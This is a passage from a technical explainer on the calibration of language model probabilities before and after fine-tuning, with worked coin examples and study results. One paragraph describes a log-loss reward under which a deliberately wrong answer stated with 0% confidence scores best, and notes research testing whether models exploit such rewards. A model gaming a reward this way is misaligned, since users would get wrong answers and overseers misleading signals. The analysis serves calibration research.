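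A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and a small penalty weight can then favour a very different one. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. The first gives correct answers 93% of the time, in nearly the right proportions, while the second gives correct answers 98% of the time but puts a probability of 0.88 on a single answer. The second scores better if the penalty weight is small enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the tendency towards a single outcome to maximising expected reward itself, and the penalty only opposes that tendency.

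### One output, many explanations

An outsider who sees only the 0.992 is back in the position of somebody watching Ana and Ben.

| Reference model's probability of "heads" | How often the coin lands heads | Penalty weight | Best output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.1 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.1 | 0.992 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.992 |
| 0.992 | 50% | any | 0.992 |

In the second row, the gap between the expected rewards is about 0.485 instead of 0.4, which makes up for the less favourable starting point. In the last row, the reward makes no difference because both answers about a fair coin earn the same on average. Changing the rewards can also produce 0.992. With a reference probability of 0.7 and a penalty weight of 0.1, this happens for a fair coin if a correct "heads" earns 1.8 and a correct "tails" earns 1.

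With the reference model and the penalty weight in hand, we can run the formula backwards, as Rafailov and colleagues do:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and we don't know its value. So we can recover the gap of 0.4 between the expected rewards for "heads" and "tails", but 5.7 and 5.3 would fit as well as 0.7 and 0.3. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt.

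If we also know that right answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, a gap of 0.4 means that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so we can recover the event probability from an output of 0.992. But this depends heavily on how close training came to the optimum. A network that output 0.999 would fall short of the best possible $J$ by only about 0.0005, yet the same calculation would give an 80% chance of heads.

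Without the penalty, hardly anything about the reward can be recovered from the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. They then study agents that act in many steps and earn a bonus for randomness, which has the same effect as a penalty for leaving a uniform reference model. With $n$ situations and $k$ possible actions in each, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to one. This leaves one number per situation undetermined, which represents how good that situation is for the agent's future.

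For a model that gives one reply and stops, this ambiguity is just the unknown constant for each prompt. It matters more for a model that searches the web before answering, because a high probability of searching could come from a reward for searching or from a reward for the better answer that follows. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for more general sets of states and actions. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, except for one overall constant.

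### Learning from comparisons

The reward in the coin example came from checking answers. For most requests there is nothing to check, so developers show annotators two responses and ask which is better. In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model first learns to predict these choices. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

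$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

The developers then fine-tune the language model on the learned reward, with the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the backwards formula for each reward. The unknown $\beta\log Z$ cancels in the difference, which leaves a loss that involves only the two models' probabilities for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

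$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

This is also a log loss, so knowing that developers trained a model "with cross-entropy" isn't enough to interpret its outputs. Here the prediction being scored is the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another. Suppose annotators prefer "heads" to "tails" in just under 60% of comparisons. With a reference probability of 0.7 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.992. The formula converts that token probability into a predicted preference rate of just under 60%. If annotators always preferred "heads", even slightly, the best output would be 1 whatever the penalty weight.

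*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes what a reward model learns from such comparisons. If annotators choose between responses in proportion to an underlying preference distribution, the best reward is the logarithm of that distribution, up to a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network recovered the distribution closely. For the coin, such a network would give "heads" about 0.6 and "tails" 0.4.

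This is a distribution over responses that annotators like, and they may like "heads" for reasons unrelated to the coin. The distribution also depends on the assumption about how annotators choose. Dumoulin and colleagues show that a wrong assumption can produce badly tuned models, and suggest that annotators with diverse views could cause problems for the same reason.

### Reward training as Bayesian inference

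The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak and colleagues argue that we should read it that way. The reference model is the prior over responses, the exponentiated reward acts as the likelihood, and the best fine-tuned model is the posterior. Since training minimises the divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, it amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by the nearest distribution in some family.

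They support this reading by comparing methods. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins the variety of a model's text, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that penalised reward training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

Other researchers reply that the penalty is mainly a practical safeguard that keeps the model near responses on which the reward model is accurate. They add that anyone who wants variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in tasks such as translation. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about why developers should want this particular optimum.

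If we take the Bayesian reading literally, the evidence could be a judge's acceptance of a reply. For the coin, the likelihood ratio is 54.6, so we can imagine a judge who accepts every reply of "heads" and about one in 55 replies of "tails". The 0.992 is then the probability that a reply from the reference model is "heads", given that the judge accepted it.

This is a real posterior probability, but its hypotheses are replies, not results of the toss. Developers also choose the strength of the evidence. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 cuts the likelihood ratio from 54.6 to 1.5 without any new information about the coin. The update is also wrong if we treat it as one about the coin. Somebody who thinks heads has a 70% chance, and then learns that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, should stay at 0.7. The formula gives 0.992 because it combines the reference model's 0.7 with a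 reward that favours the likelier side.

### A criticism of the standard objective

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that penalised reward maximisation has no good justification as a way of learning from preferences. Existing proofs show that training converges to the optimum of this objective, but not why we should want that optimum. In most of statistics, a penalty of this kind should fade as data accumulate. But if it fades here, the model collapses onto one response, and if it stays, the model can't move as far from the reference model as the data warrant.

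The paper starts instead from a target model $\pi^\dagger$, the ideal one that developers want, and assumes that annotators' choices reveal it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\pi^\dagger(y_1)^\gamma}{\pi^\dagger(y_1)^\gamma+\pi^\dagger(y_2)^\gamma}$$

Suppose the target gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Annotators then prefer "heads" about 60% of the time, and the learned reward gap is 0.42. With an even reference model and a penalty weight of 0.1, the standard objective raises the probability of "heads" to 0.986. *Beyond RLHF* corrects this by adding an entropy bonus with weight $\gamma$. Without the penalty, the optimal probabilities are proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$, which gives "heads" exactly 0.7.

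The correction makes the output a predictive distribution again, now over the target model's responses. But this requires the right value of $\gamma$, which can't be determined from comparisons alone. For example, a target of 0.84 with $\gamma=0.25$ produces the same 60% preference as a target of 0.7 with $\gamma=0.5$. The practical gain was also small. In tests on summarising online posts, models of two sizes trained with the corrected objective had win rates of 73% and 84% against human summaries, compared with 72% and 82% with the standard objective.

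### Rewards for stated probabilities

Developers can also choose a reward that makes truthful probabilities the best policy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer followed by a confidence $s$, such as "70%". With $c$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = c - (s-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $t$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

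$$E[R] = t - \big[(s-t)^2 + t(1-t)\big] = t^2 - (s-t)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is therefore highest at $s=t$, where it equals $t^2$. This is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For the coin, the expected reward is 0.49 for "heads, 70%", 0.40 for "heads, 100%" and 0.09 for "tails, 30%".

The best policy is to write "heads, 70%" every time. The stated number is an accurate event probability, but the tokens "heads" and "70%" should each have probability 1. Anyone who read the model's confidence from its token probabilities would think it was certain. Those probabilities are also misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first. Damani and colleagues observe that such a model has typically settled on an answer before it reaches the answer tokens, which inflates their probabilities.

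In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for supervised training. Their loss is the average squared error of every possible confidence from 0 to 100, weighted by the model's token probabilities. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number with the smallest expected error. If the true chance of being right is 0.667, the best output gives "67" a probability of 1.

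*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as Damani and colleagues in a different way, by averaging a reward over all risk thresholds between 0 and 1. A risk threshold is how sure a user needs to be before relying on an answer. The model maximizes this average only by reporting its confidence truthfully. The reported confidence therefore doesn't reflect any one user's tolerance for risk, and each user can apply their own threshold to it.

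Replacing the squared error in the reward with log loss is a bad choice for this purpose because it can make a deliberately wrong answer the best policy. For a fair coin, "Heads, 50%" would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana, 0%", would earn 0. A bigger bonus for correct answers would only move the problem to harder questions. Damani and colleagues show that bounded scoring rules avoid the problem if the bonus is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests rewards that a model could exploit in this way, but does not show clear evidence of it happening on practical data sets.

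The grader decides which answers count as correct. In one experiment, Damani and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. The best confidence to state is then the probability of an exact match, which is lower than the probability that the answer is true.

Some reward methods make the model's option probabilities match the true probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) and *SanSi* (2026) both discuss a reward that subtracts the model's own probability $p$ for the option it picked, so a right answer gets $1-p$ and a wrong one gets $-p$. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. If the model gives "heads" 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for "heads" and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for "tails", so training favours neither. At any other probability, one option has a higher expected reward, and the updates move the model back towards 0.7. On average,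 these updates follow the slope of the Brier score.

This works only because each update treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number. A procedure that maximised the expected reward, including the effect of $p$ on the reward, would settle at 0.6. The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides the reward by the outcome's probability, which makes the policy proportional to the reward. With expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, "heads" again gets 0.7. So knowing that a model was trained by reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell whether its output is a forecast, and even knowing the reward formula may not be enough without the update rule.

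### When the objective isn't on record

To interpret a fine-tuned model in this way, we would need to know its reference model, selected responses, rewards, penalty weights and update rules. Developers also tend to combine several stages. If each stage starts from the previous model and penalises departures from it, the effects multiply:

$$\pi_{\text{final}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}+\dots\right)$$

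Comparing the final model with the base model identifies only the sum in the exponent. Someone who didn't know about one of the stages would attribute its effect to the others.

Many developers of reasoning models use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores several responses to a prompt and rescales each reward by the group's average and spread. Dymetman treats it as optimising the penalised objective above, but Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that GRPO's rescaling and form of penalty lead to policies that differ fundamentally from those the exponential formula describes. Applying that formula to a model trained with GRPO could therefore give the wrong reward even if every setting were public.

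Some developers drop the penalty, as Damani and colleagues did. With a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty, the best output for the coin gives "heads" a probability of 1. If the trained model gives it 0.9 instead, the gap depends on when training stopped and how large the training steps were, neither of which is part of the objective.

A description such as "trained on human preferences" doesn't specify a reward function either. Korbak and colleagues point out that the learned reward depends on the annotators developers hire and the guidelines they write. In two well-known projects they cite, annotators agreed with each other in only 68% and 72% of cases. Developers can at least run their reward model on any response, but outsiders usually can't.

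Sometimes only the name of the objective is public. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. The company calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the details. An independent programmer's open version uses the reward that subtracts the model's own probability. If TypeSafe uses the same reward, a probability of 0.7 from Jev is a forecast that the option has a 70% chance of being right. But the name would also fit other rewards, including one for stated confidence, under which the option probability for heads could be close to 1 for every coin that favours heads. Users can still count how often the options that Jev gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be right.

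## What do measurements show before and after fine-tuning?

To test a model's calibration, researchers count how often it is right at each level of confidence, as users of Jev could do. They have tested many language models this way, including some before and after fine-tuning. If a base model's outputs are predictions and reward training turns them partly into choices, calibration should be good before reward training and worse after it.

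### Three ways to measure confidence

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt labels each option with a letter, and the researcher reads the model's probability for each letter. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters, which excludes other tokens, and takes the highest result as the model's confidence in its answer. Because each option has only one letter, its probability isn't split among different wordings.

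If the model answers freely, the researcher can measure its confidence by asking the same question many times. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* samples 50 replies at temperature 1 and, for most tasks, uses another language model to group replies with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies give Paris as the capital of France, in any wording, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.7.

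Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage after its answer.

These measures can disagree. For example, under the scoring-rule reward of Damani and colleagues, the best policy for the coin states a confidence of 0.7, but the sampled frequency of its answer would be 1. The argument from the training loss applies most directly to letter probabilities and sampled frequencies, because both come from the probabilities used to compute log loss. For a base model, a stated percentage is only a forecast of what people write.

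### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence. If bin $m$ contains $n_m$ answers with an average confidence of $c_m$, and a share $a_m$ of them are right, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - c_m|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a confidence of 0.95 on 50 of them and gets 45 right, which is 90%. On the other 50 it has a confidence of 0.4 and gets 15 right, which is 30%. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075.

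This model is right 60% of the time overall. If it gave the same answers but always reported a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about random guessing among four options, which has 25% accuracy and perfect calibration.

Two other measures can detect the problem. The Brier score, here the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is lower for more informative probabilities. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so uninformative confidence scores 0.5.

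| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 or 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.81 |
| Confidence always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a score based on what users gain. A user with a threshold $p$ accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least $p$, then gains $1-p$ if the answer is right and loses $p$ if it is wrong. The score is the average gain over all thresholds, which equals half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. It is 0.22 for the model in the top row and 0.18 for the other.

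Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. If a model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question and is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of an equal number of maths questions, its ECE is zero. A model that is always certain has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy, so its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

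### Early results on base models

Not all early language models were well calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that the probabilities that models such as T5 assigned to their answers were far from matching how often those answers were right.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated across BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

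Calibration also depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse. The models gave that option too little probability, and even 20 worked examples didn't help.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 was also highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU.

Log loss trains a network to forecast text, so its forecasts need not match the truth. Exam questions are a favourable case because whoever wrote the answer usually had the answer key. The next letter is therefore nearly always the right one, and any uncertainty is the network's, not the writer's. Good calibration on exams thus supports reading the letter probabilities as predictions of the right answer. But it doesn't show what the probabilities mean after an open-ended prompt, where the writer may be guessing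 or selecting what to report. It also doesn't identify a prior or a likelihood. Ana and Cara reached the same 2/3 from different priors and likelihoods, and a calibration test on that answer would give them the same score.

### From tokens to answers

Calibration on single letters doesn't guarantee calibration on answers of many tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes a reason to expect both. Suppose that on a set of questions a model gives 70% of its probability to replies that share one meaning, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every such reply by 0.64 and rescaling would lower the total from 0.7 to 0.6. The log loss per question would fall by

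$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn, which is weaker than assuming that the model is near the optimum. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues about large networks partly supports this assumption.

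A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely its answer is to be "Paris". This is plausible for a short factual answer but not for a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately. It makes no such prediction for models that write out their reasoning first or are trained on something other than log loss.

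The paper tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, the paper found no clear effect of model size on calibration. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on maths. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the 50 replies to each problem was much lower than its accuracy.

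The paper tests the mechanism by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This supports the argument from the training loss more directly than a good exam result does, because it connects calibration to what a network can learn from log loss. Still, every question had one accepted answer, and every prompt began with five worked examples.

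### After preference training

The GPT-4 report also shows the same calibration test after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Calibration was significantly worse, but the base and fine-tuned versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used. If they were also equally accurate on the MMLU questions, fine-tuning changed the probabilities much more than the number of right answers.

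*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separates the stages of fine-tuning more cleanly by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation afterwards. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss on text and preference optimisation doesn't, but the comparison covers only one family of models. Across the wider set of experiments, many fine-tuned models were overconfident, although those that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school-level maths.

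Xiao and colleagues report ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 for several preference-trained models. They attribute these errors to "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than annotators did. If annotators choose one response 60% of the time, the model might give it 95% of the two responses' combined probability. The same could then happen on exam questions, with the model putting nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

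*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that process images and text, including LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some data sets but improved on more of them. This result is evidence against a general claim that fine-tuning harms calibration. It is weaker evidence against the claim about rewards, because LLaVA's fine-tuning was supervised and used log loss.

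### After reinforcement learning on checked answers

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for right answers and tested it on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, with eight attempts at each. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained and was already overconfident, so the experiment doesn't show how reward training affects a calibrated base model.

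Damani and colleagues started from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, but measured the confidence the model stated. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
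|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with a scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward seems to have raised the model's stated confidence both on HotpotQA and elsewhere. After this training, the ECE in both cases was 1 minus the accuracy and the AUROC was 0.50, as they would be for a model that always claimed to be 100% sure. The base model's figures imply an average stated confidence of at most about 93% in each case. The ECE fell on HotpotQA and rose elsewhere, but it seems to have fallen only because accuracy rose.

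The base model's ECE of 0.53 is consistent with the good results for base models, including other Qwen models, because those results were for sampled answers and this one is for written percentages. The same kind of model can have well-calibrated answer frequencies and still write down badly calibrated percentages, so whether base models are calibrated depends on which output we measure.

### Other causes of overconfidence

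Overconfidence is what reward-based objectives predict, but it could have other causes.

Some reward models penalise expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested one that scored plain answers at 4.03, answers with emphatic phrases at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86. A language model trained on such scores could learn to sound sure without being rewarded for correct answers.

Another possible cause is reasoning before answering, which inflates the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The type of question and differences in ability between models also matter. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5. The two models differ in more than their fine-tuning, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

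These explanations fit the Mistral comparison less well, since all three versions answered the same questions in a single sentence, without reasoning first. The most likely causes are the preference objective, the data used with it, or training that overshot the annotators' preferences.

Wagner and Abend hold that a question calls for the single best answer. If they are right, a fine-tuned model's apparent poor calibration may not be a fault. The model's probabilities then describe its choice of answer, but a calibration test treats them as forecasts, which the model is no longer trained to make.

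### Can one temperature restore calibration?

Raising the temperature moves probabilities away from 0 and 1. In temperature scaling, researchers choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on questions with known answers. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, users of language models more often set the temperature by hand to vary the text. If a single temperature restored calibration on several tests, fine-tuning would have mostly sharpened the pretrained model's predictions, and we could still recover them.

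In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on human feedback. The models at first seemed very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three evaluations.

The formula for penalised reward training suggests why this could work. Suppose a model is calibrated on questions with two options, and developers then reward right answers with 1, using a penalty weight of 1/3. If the likelier option has a probability $q$ of being right, the best output after training has log odds of

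$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + 3\,(2q-1)$$

Near $q=0.5$, this is about 2.5 times the original log odds, so dividing by 2.5 nearly undoes it.

| Calibrated probability | After reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

The temperature correction works well for uncertain answers but less well for confident ones. This is only an illustration, since the models Kadavath and colleagues tested learned from human preferences rather than an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can fix. Without a penalty, for example, the best output gives probability 1 to the likelier option on every question that has one, so rescaling cannot recover the original probabilities.

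Changing the temperature does not always correct a model's outputs. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared models' outputs with target distributions on 36 prompts. For Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the average distance from the target from 0.322 to 0.252, while fine-tuning on the task reduced it to 0.140 or 0.120, depending on the method. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B did better at a lower temperature, with an average distance of 0.244 at 0.5 and 0.416 at 2. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models were still more likely to produce emphatic phrases than hedges, even at the maximum temperature.

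Data from Damani and colleagues suggest that reward training can leave useful information in the probabilities. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, almost as bad as the stated confidence. But its AUROC was 0.72, the highest of the measures they compared there, while the stated confidence was no better than chance. The probabilities were too high but tended to be higher for right answers, so a suitable relabelling could make them much better calibrated. On the other tasks the AUROC was only 0.60, so there was less useful information to recover.

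Further training can also restore calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on questions and their answers, which lowered the ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the model and its calibration settings together. Success with such methods doesn't show that the original predictions survived, because the model may have learned new ones. Success with a single temperature is better evidence that they survived, because it adds only one number.

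### Does rewarding accurate confidence work?

In the HotpotQA experiment, the scoring-rule reward, which penalises misstated confidence, reduced the ECE to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy as the right-or-wrong reward. In a similar experiment on maths problems, the scoring-rule reward gave an ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% for the right-or-wrong reward.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty, and found that most of it came from the reward. Giving the same instructions to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the scoring-rule reward still had an ECE of only 0.09 when told to skip this reasoning.

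The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to new questions. On the six other tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, about half the base model's but still large. Stating accurate confidence earns the most reward on the training questions, but a stated 70% on a different kind of question isn't yet a reliable forecast.

Ma and colleagues dispute that the method leaves accuracy unharmed. In their tests with Qwen3-8B on five maths benchmarks, the method was on average 4.3 percentage points less accurate than their own, which was as accurate as plain right-or-wrong training. They prove that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, the parameter change that most directly improves accuracy makes calibration worse. This is compatible with the proof that the most accurate policy can also be perfectly calibrated, because the conflict arises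 during training, before the model reaches that policy.

To solve this, they reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward adjusts only its own part of the reply. They also compare the confidence with the share of right answers among several attempts at the question, as well as with the result of one attempt. The ECE averaged 0.128 over the five benchmarks, compared with 0.435 for the original model. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains on the gap between a model's confidence before an attempt and the checked result, and also reports gains in calibration and task performance.

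Calibrated statements can still be inconsistent with each other. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question from their models and added up the average confidence for each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. With the scoring-rule reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. They were often higher on other data sets, though not as high as with the right-or-wrong reward. If a model outputs "Paris, 70%" in one reply and "Lyon, 60%" in another, the two replies can't express a single set of beliefs, even if each percentage is well calibrated on average.
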